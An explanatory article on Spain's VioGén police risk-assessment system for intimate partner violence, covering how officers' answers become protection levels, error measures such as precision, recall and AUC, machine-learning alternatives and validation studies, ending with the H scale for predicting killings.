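# Machine-learning risk assessment for intimate partner violence and the allocation of police protection

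## Why police score the risk of repeat partner violence

Intimate partner violence is physical, sexual or psychological violence, threats or control by a current or former partner. Storey and Strand (2016), in *The Influence of Victim Vulnerability and Gender on Police Officers' Assessment*, cite a meta-analysis estimating that 30% of women worldwide and 19.3% in Western Europe experience it during their lives. Police in North America receive more calls about it than about any other category of incident, according to Pham, Nunes and colleagues (2025), in *The Factor Structure of Intimate Partner Violence Risk*.

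Police who take a report of partner violence have to find out what happened and judge what may happen next. Unlike in most crimes, they typically know who the next victim would be, as Storey and Strand point out, so they can direct protection at a particular person. To decide how much protection the victim needs, many forces use a risk assessment, a structured estimate of how likely the man is to attack her again within some period.

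Spain scores this risk nationally. Under its 2004 law on gender violence, the cabinet decided in December 2006 to create a common police database for assessing each victim's risk and choosing her protection, according to the official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). The Interior Ministry launched the system, VioGén, in July 2007. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 831,500 women and made over 7.1 million assessments, according to the current police protocol (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, *Instrucción 1/2025*, 2025). VioGén covers only men's violence against women, and researchers developed most of the other tools with the same cases in mind.

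### What police can do, and for how many

The Spanish protocol lists measures for four levels of risk, and each level adds to the ones below it. At low risk, a woman gets emergency numbers, advice on protecting herself and information about a mobile alarm service, and an officer contacts her in person or by phone. If the man has a gun licence, police ask him to hand in his weapons. At medium risk, officers interview her face to face, occasionally watch her home, her workplace and her children's school, go with her to court if they see a danger, and check that he is obeying any court order. At high risk, they watch his movements frequently, at random times, and ask the prosecutor's office to have him electronically tagged. At extreme risk, an officer stays with her until the man is no longer an imminent threat.

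Police in other countries have similar options. Storey and Strand found that Swedish officers most often recommended a restraining order, a short stay in a flat at a secret address, a lawyer for the victim, or contact with a shelter. Some of these measures depend on a court granting the order or a shelter having a free bed.

Early in December 2026, police were following 106,553 active cases in VioGén, of which 89,479 were at low risk, 16,115 at medium, 937 at high and 22 at extreme, according to Región Digital's *Extremadura registra 3.046 casos activos por violencia de género* (2026). Guarding one woman round the clock with a single officer takes 168 hours a week, so it needs more than four full-time officers. Doing this for every active case would take well over 400,000 officers. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad counted 31,352 police users of VioGén in January 2025, and most of them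 presumably had other duties too. Even for low-risk cases, the protocol lets police choose between a visit and a phone call according to the "medios disponibles" (available means).

Police therefore rank cases by risk. About one case in a hundred is rated high or extreme risk, and the number of these cases barely changes. Europa Press' *Interior sitúa en 106.992 los casos activos por violencia de género* (2026) gave 1,046 for the previous month, and the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) gave 1,011 out of 104,770 in October 2025.

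Protection also disrupts the woman's life, which is a reason to limit it apart from money and staff. Under the Spanish protocol, police advise women at high risk to delete their social media profiles and change their phone numbers, and women at extreme risk to adopt a new digital identity. A shelter may keep a woman alive but also take her away from her job and neighbours. The man under surveillance may not yet have faced a trial. Pham and colleagues also cite research on offenders generally, which finds that interventions work best when their intensity matches the level of risk. If so, ranking cases by risk would make sense even for a police force with officers to spare.

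Spain's code of criminal procedure requires police who come into contact with a victim to assess her particular circumstances so that the protection fits them. *Protocolo Cero*, the protocol for first contact with women who have not filed a complaint, sets out this duty. The law does not specify how police should turn those circumstances into a ranking.

### Three ways to rank cases

Storey and Strand regard officers' judgement as inaccurate when it rests on experience alone. Every tool in use tries to improve on it by making the officer work through a list of risk factors, but the tools differ in how they use the answers.

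In structured professional judgement, the officer combines the risk factors. The main police example is the Brief Spousal Assault Form for the Evaluation of Risk (B-SAFER), a shortened version of the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment (SARA), a Canadian guide whose risk factors came from published research and clinical experience. B-SAFER first had ten items about the man, such as escalation, breaches of court orders and substance use. A 2010 revision added five about the victim, including extreme fear and an unsafe living situation. The officer marks each item as absent, partly present or present, then decides without a formula whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high.

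This lets officers consider unusual facts that a form doesn't cover, but it also makes their decisions hard to check. Storey and Strand studied 867 Swedish cases and could not tell whether a second officer would have given the same rating, because these were live cases and each was rated only once.

A rule-based tool combines risk factors using fixed arithmetic. The American nursing researcher Jacquelyn Campbell developed an early one, the Danger Assessment, in 1985 to estimate a woman's risk of being killed by her partner. The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA) estimates the risk of a further assault. It has thirteen yes-or-no items that follow-up studies linked to repeat violence and that an officer can answer at the scene or from the files, such as whether the man threatened to harm or kill the woman, confined her, or assaulted her when she was pregnant. Each "yes" adds one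 point to the score.

Most later tools give some answers more points than others. Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2021), in *A Twist in Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Tools*, compared ten tools and found that the usual weight is an odds ratio: the odds of the outcome among past cases with the risk factor, divided by the odds among cases without it. The tool adds up the weights and uses cut-offs chosen by its developers to divide the totals into levels. VioGén works this way, but the officer may change the result. The weights are often based on small samples. ODARA uses 581 cases and the current Danger Assessment 634, compared with 6,613 for VioGén.

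A learned model also starts from past cases, but an algorithm fits the whole scoring function to them at once. The practical difference is that the effect of one factor can depend on the others. In a weighted sum, a threat adds the same number of points whatever else the man has done. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, can raise the score for a threat only if he has also broken a court order. A random forest averages the results of many such trees. This flexibility may capture real patterns if there are enough cases, but with too few, the model fits chance patterns in the sample.

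Machine-learning methods are general-purpose tools from statistics and computer science, and researchers were late to apply them to partner violence. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of 353 homeless young people and the other of 1,816 married women in South Africa. Both used survey answers to identify who was experiencing violence, which is a different problem from estimating whether a man already known to the police will attack again. Estimating that requires police records followed over time, and Spain has an unusually large store of them. The team used 46,047 new cases from 2016 and 2017, and ran its experiments outside VioGén, the working system. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad states that VioGén contains no machine learning and that its cut-offs do not change as cases accumulate, so press descriptions of it as an artificial intelligence are misleading.

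### Counting the errors

All three kinds of tool make mistakes, and the same terms describe them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women who have reported a partner, 100 are attacked again over the next six months. A tool flags 200 of the 1,000 for extra protection, including 60 of the 100 who are attacked again.

| | Attacked again | Not attacked again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
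| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 40 women the tool missed are false negatives. The 140 women it flagged who were not attacked are false positives. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

Precision is the share of flagged women who are attacked again, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. Recall is the share of women attacked again whom the tool had flagged, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two into one figure, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In this example, F1 is 2 × 0.30 × 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.40.

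At a precision of 30%, the 200 women flagged include 60 of the 100, three times the 20 that flagging 200 women at random would find on average. Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool gets right, is a worse guide. A tool that flagged nobody would protect no one, yet it would be right about 900 women, compared with 820 for this tool.

These figures depend on the threshold the police choose. If they flag only the 50 highest scores and 25 of those women suffer an attack, precision rises to 50% and recall drops to 25%. Statistics alone can't determine which threshold is better. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but hardly anyone who works on the problem believes a needless patrol is as bad as a missed attack. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues hold that, within the limits of resources, it is always better to overprotect a woman than to protect her too little.

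The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a tool ranks women by risk, without requiring a cutoff score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who suffered another attack had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented tool sorts women into only two groups, so many pairs tie, and its AUC is 0.72, which is close to what real tools achieve. Pham and colleagues report values between 0.65 and 0.74 for ODARA and an average of 0.63 for the SARA. For B-SAFER they cite 0.76 in a study of 40 imprisoned men, where the outcome was any new offence, and 0.55, barely better than guessing, in a study of 158 men in court-ordered treatment, where the outcome was partner violence.

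A tool with a respectable AUC can still produce many false alarms when the event it predicts is rare. The next table applies the same tool to 100,000 women as attacks become rarer, assuming that its recall stays at 60% and that it still flags 140 in every 900 women who are not attacked.

| Base rate | Women attacked | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 | 30% |
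| 1% | 1,000 | 600 | 15,400 | 3.75% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 60 | 15,540 | 0.38% |

The AUC is 0.72 in every row because the tool ranks women equally well in each. But in the last row, police would have to protect 260 women to reach one whom the man will attack, and they would still miss 40 of the 100 who will be attacked. This is the basic difficulty with predicting killings. They are so much rarer than repeat assaults that even when a tool identifies a group of women whose risk of death is many times the average, almost all of them will survive.

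### What police records leave out

Researchers know only about attacks that left a record, whereas the example assumed that every repeat attack was known. Studies also use different records. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues count a new event that the victim reports before her next scheduled review. Pham and colleagues count new charges or convictions for violence over an average of four years, which leaves out incidents that police heard about but did not pursue. They also include violence against a different partner, for which VioGén would open a separate case, since the Ministerio del Interior defines a case as one woman and one man. Rates of "repeat violence" from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

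Definitions of repeat violence based on records miss attacks that nobody reports. Police can learn of violence from neighbours or open a case on their own initiative, but much of the violence between partners at home has no other witness. A woman who never contacts the police gets no score, and if she reports one attack but not a second, her case appears in the data as one without repeat violence.

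How much this distorts the results depends on which victims stay silent. If the 100 recorded attacks among the 1,000 women are only half of the real ones, another 100 women were attacked but did not report it. If these women resemble the victims who reported, the tool flagged 60 of them too. Recall is still 60%, but precision is 60% instead of 30%, because many apparent false alarms were correct. If the silent women mostly got low scores from the tool, it may have flagged only 10 of them. It would then have flagged 70 of the 200 victims, a recall of 35%, though the police records would be identical in both cases.

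Storey and Strand describe women who are geographically isolated, or reluctant to call the police, as more exposed to further violence. The same circumstances make a second attack less likely to enter police records. An algorithm that fits its weights to those records will therefore underestimate the effect of isolation, as will a researcher who calculates odds ratios by hand. Police attention can create the opposite bias. A woman whom officers visit often has more chances to mention a new threat than one who gets an occasional phone call, so a high score that brings more visits may partly produce the reports that later seem to confirm it. Adding more cases from police files would not correct either bias. That would take another source, such as interviews with the women themselves.

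## How VioGén turns police answers into a protection level

The Spanish records that researchers study begin as a police officer's answers on a form. VioGén adds up the answers, and the total largely determines how closely police protect the woman and how soon they must reassess her case.

### From the 2004 law to a national system

The 2004 law required police to follow a common protocol, and required health services, courts, police and social services to plan their work together. *Integral Monitoring System in Cases of Gender Violence*, by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and colleagues, explains that the Interior Ministry built VioGén to meet both requirements by having police assess each woman's risk and having the institutions dealing with her share information. Three of the paper's four authors worked at the ministry, so it is a good source on how the system works but a weaker one on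 how well it works.

VioGén opened on 26 July 2007 as a web application. The National Police, the Guardia Civil (a national force that covers mainly rural areas) and Navarre's regional police use it. Baena (2026), in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*, counts 862 local forces with access, up from just over 300 in 2018. Catalonia and the Basque Country, home to about a fifth of Spain's population, have their own police and risk protocols, and their cases are not included in the national figures. Judges, prosecutors, prisons, forensic institutes and social services can also log in, though in 2018 only police could open a case.

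The forms have changed several times. The first VPR had 16 indicators and the first VPER had 17. In April 2014 three ministers agreed to revise them. Police specialists and academics from two universities then worked on version 4.0, which had 39 items in the VPR and 43 in the VPER. A new protocol took effect on 13 March 2019, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 5/2021* (2021). The current protocol, written for a rebuilt platform called VioGén 2, took effect on 30 June 2025. According to Baena, the form now in use has 35 items.

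### The first report

Suppose a woman named Marta walks into a police station in Valencia. She told her husband she was leaving him, and he pushed her against a wall and threatened to kill her. Under the current protocol of the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, the officer first searches VioGén for both names, since either may already appear in a case with somebody else. If they have no case together, the officer opens one.

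The officers who begin the investigation then complete the VPR. They must not give it to Marta to fill in, and they should check her account against other sources, such as her husband, witnesses, relatives, documents and colleagues who went to the flat. They have to finish before she leaves the station, even if she decides not to file a complaint. They then have up to 72 hours, or until they send the file to the court if that is sooner, to correct the form and replace some of the answers they marked "don't know". Only the last version stays on record.

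The questions cover the latest attack and earlier ones, the man, the woman, her children and any aggravating circumstances. Among the indicators that the protocol names are these:

- He has planned or threatened to harm her.
- He shows exaggerated jealousy or suspects her of infidelity.
- He has a history of violence or an addiction.
- She has said that she intends to end the relationship.

Version 4.0 also took account of whether each of them had a job, whether the woman had a disability and whether she had children to look after.

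VioGén leaves out some factors that influence violence because police officers can't judge them. González Álvarez and colleagues mention mental disorders and the beliefs a man uses to justify his violence. They would like forensic psychologists to make the full assessment in every reported case, but Spain doesn't have enough of them. The ministry's manual, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), describes the result as a probability that helps a professional decide, and adds that it never proves what the woman has reported.

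### From answers to a score

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues write VioGén's weighted sum as:

score = w · ans = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here w is the list of weights and ans is the list of answers, where 1 means an indicator is present and 0 means it is absent.

Each weight is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of cases in which it happened divided by the number in which it didn't. An invented sample of 1,000 past cases shows how to calculate the weight for threats.

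| | Repeat violence within six months | No repeat violence | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had threatened her | 60 | 240 | 0.25 |
| He had not | 70 | 630 | 0.11 |

Dividing 0.25 by 0.11 (more exactly, 0.111) gives an odds ratio of 2.25, so a "yes" to threats adds 2.25 points. An odds ratio of 1 would mean repeat violence was equally common with and without threats. VioGén's weights came from 6,613 real cases from 2015, and the outcome measured was repeat violence within six months.

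The protocol doesn't print the weights, so those in Marta's example are invented too.

| Indicator | Answer | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to harm her | Yes | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Exaggerated jealousy | Yes | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Serious physical violence | Yes | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| She intends to leave him | Yes | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| History of violence or addiction | Don't know | 1.90 | 0 |
| Total | | | 6.75 |

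VioGén compares the total score with a set of thresholds and recommends the highest level whose threshold the score reaches. If medium risk starts at 7 points, high at 11 and extreme at 15, Marta is rated low risk. The next morning an officer finds that her husband has a conviction for assault. The last answer changes from "don't know" to "yes", which raises the score to 8.65 and the recommended level to medium, although the danger itself is the same as the day before. The example assumes that a "don't know" adds no points, which is the natural reading of the formula, and it shows why the protocol discourages officers from leaving answers as "don't know".

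The weights came from data, but according to Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues, the developers set the thresholds by "ad-hoc rules based on their expertise". "Medium" therefore reflects the designers' decision and doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. That isn't necessarily a fault, since statistics alone can't settle how much risk justifies a patrol outside a woman's home.

The sum also has a technical weakness. Statisticians normally combine odds ratios by multiplying them or, equivalently, adding their logarithms. If VioGén adds the raw ratios, as in the published description, an indicator with no relation to repeat violence still adds a full point, because its odds ratio is 1. Several weak indicators can then outweigh a strong one. A man with four indicators of 1.4 each scores 5.6, more than a man with a single indicator of 5. Multiplying would reverse the order, since 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4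 × 1.4 is about 3.8.

Multiplying odds ratios that were calculated separately for each indicator counts some of the same danger twice when indicators overlap. For example, men who threaten their partners are often jealous too. A regression or machine-learning model corrects for this overlap by fitting all the weights together. VioGén contains no machine learning and keeps the separate weights.

The officer sees the recommended level and decides on the applied level. The protocol allows officers to raise the recommended level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't capture, but never to lower it. González Álvarez and colleagues report that officers accept the recommendation about 95% of the time. If a mistaken "yes" raises a woman's level, the officer can correct the answer but can't lower the level directly.

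### The H scale and cases of special relevance

The score just described estimates the risk of any repeat violence, most of which is not lethal. VioGén therefore makes a second calculation, the H scale, based on signs that the man may kill. The 2020 manual calls the two calculations together a "Protocolo Dual". If particular indicators occur together, VioGén marks the case as *especial relevancia* (special relevance), meaning that very serious or lethal violence is significantly more likely.

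When a case has the mark, VioGén writes a notice warning the judge and the prosecutor that it could become lethal and recommending a further assessment by forensic specialists. Officers also have to explain the danger to the woman and tell her which indicators matter most in her case. In these cases, they ask the prosecutor to have the man electronically tagged from medium risk upwards, rather than only from high risk. They also have to wait at least seven days before the first follow-up assessment if the risk is medium or high, because the ministry wants to prevent a sharp fall in the score during a critical period.

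The protocol gives no formula for how the mark changes the level. The caseload offers a clue, though. Baena reports the ministry's figures for 31 August 2026:

| Level | Active cases | Of special relevance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,016 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 16,355 | 12,915 | 79% |
| High | 1,157 | 1,110 | 96% |
| Extreme | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Total | 106,549 | 14,046 | 13% |

None of the marked cases is rated low risk, most likely because a high H score raises a case to at least medium, whatever its score for repeat violence. The protocol's special rules for marked cases fit this explanation, since they mention only medium, high and extreme risk. Some overlap between the two calculations is inevitable because an indicator such as threats can count towards both, but that alone is unlikely to leave the low level completely empty.

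If so, the medium level now combines women whose partners are moderately likely to attack again in any way with a much larger number whose cases resemble those that end in killings. The two groups get broadly the same patrols and visits, apart from the request for a tag and the slower first review.

### What each level brings

Marta's case is now at medium risk, and in this example VioGén has also marked it as having special relevance. Police must carry out the measures set for each level. The table summarizes the main measures and gives the maximum time allowed between routine reviews.

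| Level | For the woman | For the man | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Request to hand in licensed weapons | 60 days with a court measure in force, 90 days without |
| Medium | Personal interview, occasional patrols, company at court, transfer to a shelter if needed | Regular checks that he obeys court measures | 30 days |
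| High | Talk about moving elsewhere if police have not found him, advice to change her phone number | Occasional interviews, frequent surveillance at random times, request for a tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent guard, watch at her children's school | Intensive control of his movements | 72 hours |

The level therefore determines both the protection a woman receives and when police will reconsider it. A woman wrongly scored as low risk gets less protection and waits longer for the next scheduled review, which could correct the mistake.

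Officers visiting a woman should wear plain clothes and drive unmarked cars where possible, so that neighbours don't learn of her situation. They also agree a personal security plan with her, usually at the first follow-up. The plan starts as a list of precautions, and officers strike out any that don't fit her circumstances. Police had drawn up 76,395 such plans by the end of 2017.

If a level's compulsory measures call for more than the local unit can provide, the officer has to tell superiors who can assign more staff, and record the problem in VioGén. The protocol doesn't lower the level. Researchers therefore can't assume that a woman received all the protection her applied level required.

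### Reviews and closure

A judge grants Marta a restraining order. Police now have to complete the first VPER no later than 15 days after the VPR and, because of the mark, no earlier than seven. The VPER has its own weights. Version 4.0 combined 34 indicators of risk with 9 of protection. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues describe answers beyond yes or no. Officers grade some items as slight, serious or very serious. For others they choose between "underestimate", "overestimate" and "equal", apparently to compare the woman's own view of the danger with the police view.

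The police protocol also treats a couple's return to living together after the report as a sign of continuing risk, and VioGén alerts officers if the couple's addresses match. If Marta and her husband move back in together while the order is in force, police have to report a breach to the court, even if she wanted to live with him again.

The form that officers use for a new incident has changed. In the version that Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues studied, officers recorded a new incident on a VPER. Under the 2025 protocol, they complete the VPR again after a new complaint or a breach of a court order, and use the VPER for periods without a known incident or for new information that doesn't amount to one. VPER data from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable, because the older forms include new incidents and the newer ones don't.

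No further incidents occur in Marta's case. Police review her every 30 days, and after three months the VPER gives a low risk level. Her case stays active because the restraining order is still in force, and police now review it at least every 60 days. The order expires after eight months. Police could then close an ordinary low-risk case if they had spoken to the woman at least once and saw no conditions for another attack.

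Marta's case first needs a period of supervision, because VioGén marked it as one of special relevance within the past year. Police also supervise cases that were at medium risk or above within the past three months, and those in which the woman filed at least two further complaints in the first six months. Supervision lasts three months, and police can extend it twice, by three months each time. For Marta it begins with a personal interview and a new VPER. At the end of the three months, police complete another VPER and contact her husband to find out whether his situation has become a threat to her. If the level is still low after a final interview, the case becomes inactive, about eleven months after she walked into the station.

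An inactive case stays in the database. A new complaint or a breach of an order reopens it with a fresh VPR. Police delete the case only after a final acquittal or a definitive dismissal of the charges, or when the legal period for cancelling a conviction has passed.

Some cases close even though the danger may be as great as before. Police can suspend protection if the man is in prison, if either person dies, if the woman has gone abroad, or if police have failed to find her for three months. They can also suspend it if she repeatedly refuses protection, her level is low or medium, and no court measure applies. They must inform the judge and the prosecutor in every case. Many of these cases will show no repeat violence in the data, including those of women whom police couldn't find.

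### What VioGén 2 changed

Much of the 2025 protocol consolidates the six earlier instructions it replaced, on subjects such as men with several victims, women who refuse protection and the closing of cases. The largest change to the risk scale was the removal of its lowest level. The Ministerio de Igualdad's *Atención policial* records that VioGén previously had five levels, the lowest of which was *no apreciado*, usually translated as "unappreciated". It meant police had found no more risk than a woman in the general population would face.

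The ministry says it abolished this level because its label was an odd thing to tell a woman who had just reported her partner, and because some women at this level later suffered serious attacks. "Low risk" now means the risk of an average woman among those who have reported violence, so the comparison group has changed as well as the label.

The change also affects review deadlines. In the version studied in 2021, the deadlines were 72 hours for extreme risk, 7 days for high, 30 for medium and 60 for low. Cases at the "unappreciated" level had a 60-day deadline if there was a protection order and no scheduled review otherwise. All active low-risk cases now have a deadline, so women without an order who would once have been rated "unappreciated" get a scheduled review. But women who would already have been rated low risk and have no court measure may now wait 90 days instead of 60.

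The former lowest level covered a substantial share of cases. González Álvarez and colleagues report the caseload for July 2018, which can be compared with the figures for August 2026.

| Level | 31 July 2018 | 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unappreciated | 26,111 (46.8%) | abolished |
| Low | 24,555 (44.0%) | 89,016 (83.5%) |
| Medium | 4,956 (8.9%) | 16,355 (15.3%) |
| High | 188 (0.3%) | 1,157 (1.1%) |
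| Extreme | 13 (0.02%) | 21 (0.02%) |
| Total active | 55,823 | 106,549 |

The 2026 total leaves out 4,617 supervised cases, and it has barely moved since.

The number of women at medium risk or above more than tripled in eight years, from 5,157 to 17,533. This doesn't show that three times as many men had become dangerous, because during that period the ministry revised the forms, introduced the mark of special relevance and rewrote the rules for closing cases. Without the 14,046 marked cases, only 3,487 women remain at medium risk or above, fewer than in 2018. Some of the marked cases would have reached medium risk without the H scale, so this comparison doesn't measure the scale's effect exactly, but it suggests that the new rule accounts for a large part of the rise.

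The current protocol also keeps a 2023 rule that lets police warn a woman about a man's past. By June 2026, 86,990 of the 800,119 men in VioGén had complaints from two or more women. Police may tell a woman that her partner is one of them only if her level is high or extreme, or medium with special relevance, and the violence she reports is serious. All four indicators listed earlier, from threats to her intention to leave, must also be present, and the earlier complaints must normally date from the past five years. The officer then decides whether a warning is proportionate. If it is, police tell the woman only that the man's data are in the system and that this adds to her risk, not what he did.

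### The next protocol

Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reported on 3 December that the Interior Ministry was preparing a new assessment protocol, with risk factors drawn from an analysis of dozens of killings and attempted killings. A caretaker government was by then in office, and the next government will have to put the protocol into force. Until it does, police continue to use the 2025 rules.

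VioGén already collects material for this kind of analysis. After a killing or an attempted killing, a specialist police unit must add a report of everything it has found out about the case. These reports can reveal warning signs that no current question covers. To give a new sign a weight, the ministry also needs to know how common it is among men who did not try to kill. For example, if 40 of 50 killers were jealous, but so were 80% of the other men in VioGén, the odds ratio for jealousy would be 1, meaning that jealousy did not distinguish the killers from the others.

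## Validation studies of VioGén's scores

To test a risk score, researchers record it when a woman first reports her partner, wait for a fixed period, and check which women report him again. If the score works, women with higher scores report new violence more often. Officers fill in the risk assessment form before the follow-up period, so the outcome can't influence their answers. Teams that include Interior Ministry and police staff have published several such studies of VioGén.

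### Which indicators predicted a new report

VPR4.0 and VPER4.0 came from a study that López-Ossorio, González Álvarez and colleagues reported in *Risk factors related to intimate partner violence police recidivism in Spain* (2017). They listed 65 possible indicators with the help of academics and ten experienced police officers. For two months in autumn 2015, police in 46 provinces filled in trial forms for every new case, 6,613 in all, alongside the forms already in use.

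Within six months, 490 of the women (7.4%) had reported the same man again, most of them in the first three months. The researchers read the police reports on 368 of these cases and classed 63% of the new violence as mild and 37% as serious or very serious. Psychological violence was more common than physical.

Relative risks were calculated for the indicators on the first-report form by dividing the rate of new reports among cases with an indicator by the rate among cases without it. A value of 1 means the two rates are equal.

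| Indicator | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| He controls her physically | 2.01 |
| He has breached the conditions of a sentence before | 1.85 |
| He used a knife or other blade | 1.84 |
| He controls her in any way | 1.80 |
| He has threatened suicide | 1.68 |
| He has a criminal record | 1.64 |
| He is exaggeratedly jealous | 1.54 |
| She has told him she wants to end the relationship | 1.48 |
| She thinks he could attack her very violently or kill her | 1.33 |
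| He has used physical violence | 0.99 |
| She is a foreigner | 0.73 |

Even the strongest of these only modestly separates women who reported again from those who did not. If the overall rate of 7.4% also holds for the cases where officers answered the question about control, about 9.5% of women with a controlling partner reported him again, compared with 5.3% of the others. Physical violence made no difference, partly because about two-thirds of the women had reported it. The man's record and his behaviour towards the woman over the previous months predicted a new report better than the attack that brought her to the police.

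The low figure for foreign women may come from the way the study measured repeat violence. On a conference poster, Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues cite the ministry's explanation that women born abroad suffer fewer new attacks after a first report, but suggest that these women may suffer as many attacks and go back to the police less often. Killings are a useful check because they come to light whether or not the woman reports anything. Between 2015 and 2021, women born abroad made up 41 of the 84 women killed after an earlier report. In the 6,613 cases, about 34% of the women were foreign nationals. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, since some women born abroad have Spanish nationality, but they don't suggest that foreign women are safer after reporting.

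The follow-up form produced far larger odds ratios: 12 if the man had physically approached the woman, 6.7 if he had contacted her by phone or online, and 4.4 if she had gone back to living with him. The odds ratio was 0.06 if he had kept his distance. López-Ossorio and colleagues call these indicators good predictors, but for this form they compared 240 assessments that officers made because of a new report with 3,727 routine reviews. An officer who ticks "he approached her" after a new report may just be describing the reported incident. The odds ratios show how cases with a new incident differ from cases without one. Only forms filled in before the incident could show whether the same answers predict it. A further 2,640 women had no follow-up form because police had suspended their cases after a court dismissal.

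### How well the scores separate cases

The ministry designed the two forms to avoid different errors. According to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), the VPR should miss as few cases of repeat violence as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. The VPER should then remove false alarms as officers get to know the case. In the terms these studies use, the VPR is designed for high sensitivity, also called recall, and the VPER for high specificity, which is the share of women without repeat violence whom the form does not flag.

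The ministry's researchers validated the two forms on the 6,613 cases and also checked whether different assessors rated the same case alike. They compared the results with RVD-BCN, the Barcelona protocol used in Catalonia, and reported values within the range that meta-analyses give for such tools. Agreement between assessors matters because a score that depends on who is on duty can't predict much. But agreement between assessors, or between two questionnaires built on similar risk factors, doesn't show that the ratings are correct.

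A risk assessment tool usually performs best on the cases used to set its weights, so a test on new cases is more informative. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019), by López-Ossorio and two colleagues, covers 7,147 new reports followed for 320 days. In that time, 14.3% of the women reported new violence. Sensitivity was 79%, specificity 35% and the AUC 0.62.

| | New report | No new report | Total |
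|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 807 | 3,981 | 4,788 |
| Not flagged | 215 | 2,144 | 2,359 |
| Total | 1,022 | 6,125 | 7,147 |

The form flagged two-thirds of all the women, including four in five of those who later reported new violence. About 17% of the flagged women reported new violence, compared with 9% of the others. Higher scores also went with earlier attacks. But a police force that had only these two groups to go by would know little about whom to protect first.

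The 91% of unflagged women who made no new report sounds impressive until one remembers that 86% of all the women made none.

The designers' preference for false alarms over missed cases explains the low specificity but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff they chose. An AUC of 0.62 is close to the SARA's average and below the range reported for ODARA. The next version, VPR5.0, did slightly better. *Intimate Partner Homicide Risk Assessment by Police in Spain* (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.64, with a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 34%.

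The scores seem more useful at the top of the scale. López-Ossorio and colleagues report that 54.1% of VPR5.0's classifications at the two highest levels were correct, which apparently means that just over half of these women suffered new violence. However, very few cases reach those levels, so they barely affect the AUC, and the percentage is probably based on a small number of women.

*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) reworks figures for 407 cases from an earlier study (2016), in which only 39 cases were at medium risk or above. Its researchers counted every level from low upwards as "at risk" and only "unappreciated" as "not at risk". After three months, 17 of the 196 women counted as at risk had reported again, as had 3 of the other 211. Sensitivity was therefore 85%, but with only 20 women reporting again, one more missed case would have cut it to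 80%. VPR4.0 flagged two-thirds of all women, which suggests that its test also counted low-risk women as at risk. If so, its sensitivity measures how well the form separated the lowest level from all the others, but not whether it could distinguish medium cases from high ones.

González Álvarez and colleagues found that the follow-up form, the VPER, did less well on the new cases in one respect, as the results at each risk level had shifted somewhat since the validation. The fit was best at the lower levels. They attributed this to officers using the form according to their own judgement and experience. After the re-test, they proposed shorter versions of both forms.

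*Protective order violation in gender-based violence* tests the VPR4.0 indicators on a different outcome, breaches of protection orders, in 4,745 cases with an order. Men breached the order in 23.9% of these cases, and about half of the breaches were violent. The indicators describing the man predicted breaches best.

### A separate scale for killings

To develop a scale for killings, López-Ossorio and colleagues compared 159 women killed by a partner or former partner between 2006 and 2018, about a fifth of all such killings in Spain in that period, with 2,000 women chosen at random from those who had reported violence in late 2016 and survived. They used past killings because following new cases for a few months would have captured too few to produce a scale. At the 2026 rate, a group of 6,613 women followed for six months would most likely include no killing or just one.

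The first comparison was between all 159 killings and 600 of the other cases. Of the 35 indicators in VPR5.0, 13 were significantly more common among the killings. Suicide threats by the man had the highest odds ratio (8.1), followed by his money or work problems (6.3), addiction in the woman (5.1), a history of domestic violence in her family (4.1) and a mental disorder in the man (3.4). Jealousy (1.5) and controlling behaviour (1.7) had much lower odds ratios.

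The researchers tried to build these weights into the existing score, but whatever improved the prediction of killings worsened the prediction of repeat violence. They instead made a separate H scale, which adds up the odds ratios of the 13 indicators. A total of up to 3.232 counts as low, up to 12.883 as medium, and anything more as high. A man who is only jealous and controlling scores exactly 3.232, which is low. Suicide threats alone put a man in the medium band, and suicide threats combined with money problems put him in the high band.

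They checked the scale on 623 cases, 63 of them killings. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| H scale | Women | Killed | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 349 | 10 | 3% |
| Medium | 195 | 23 | 12% |
| High | 79 | 30 | 38% |

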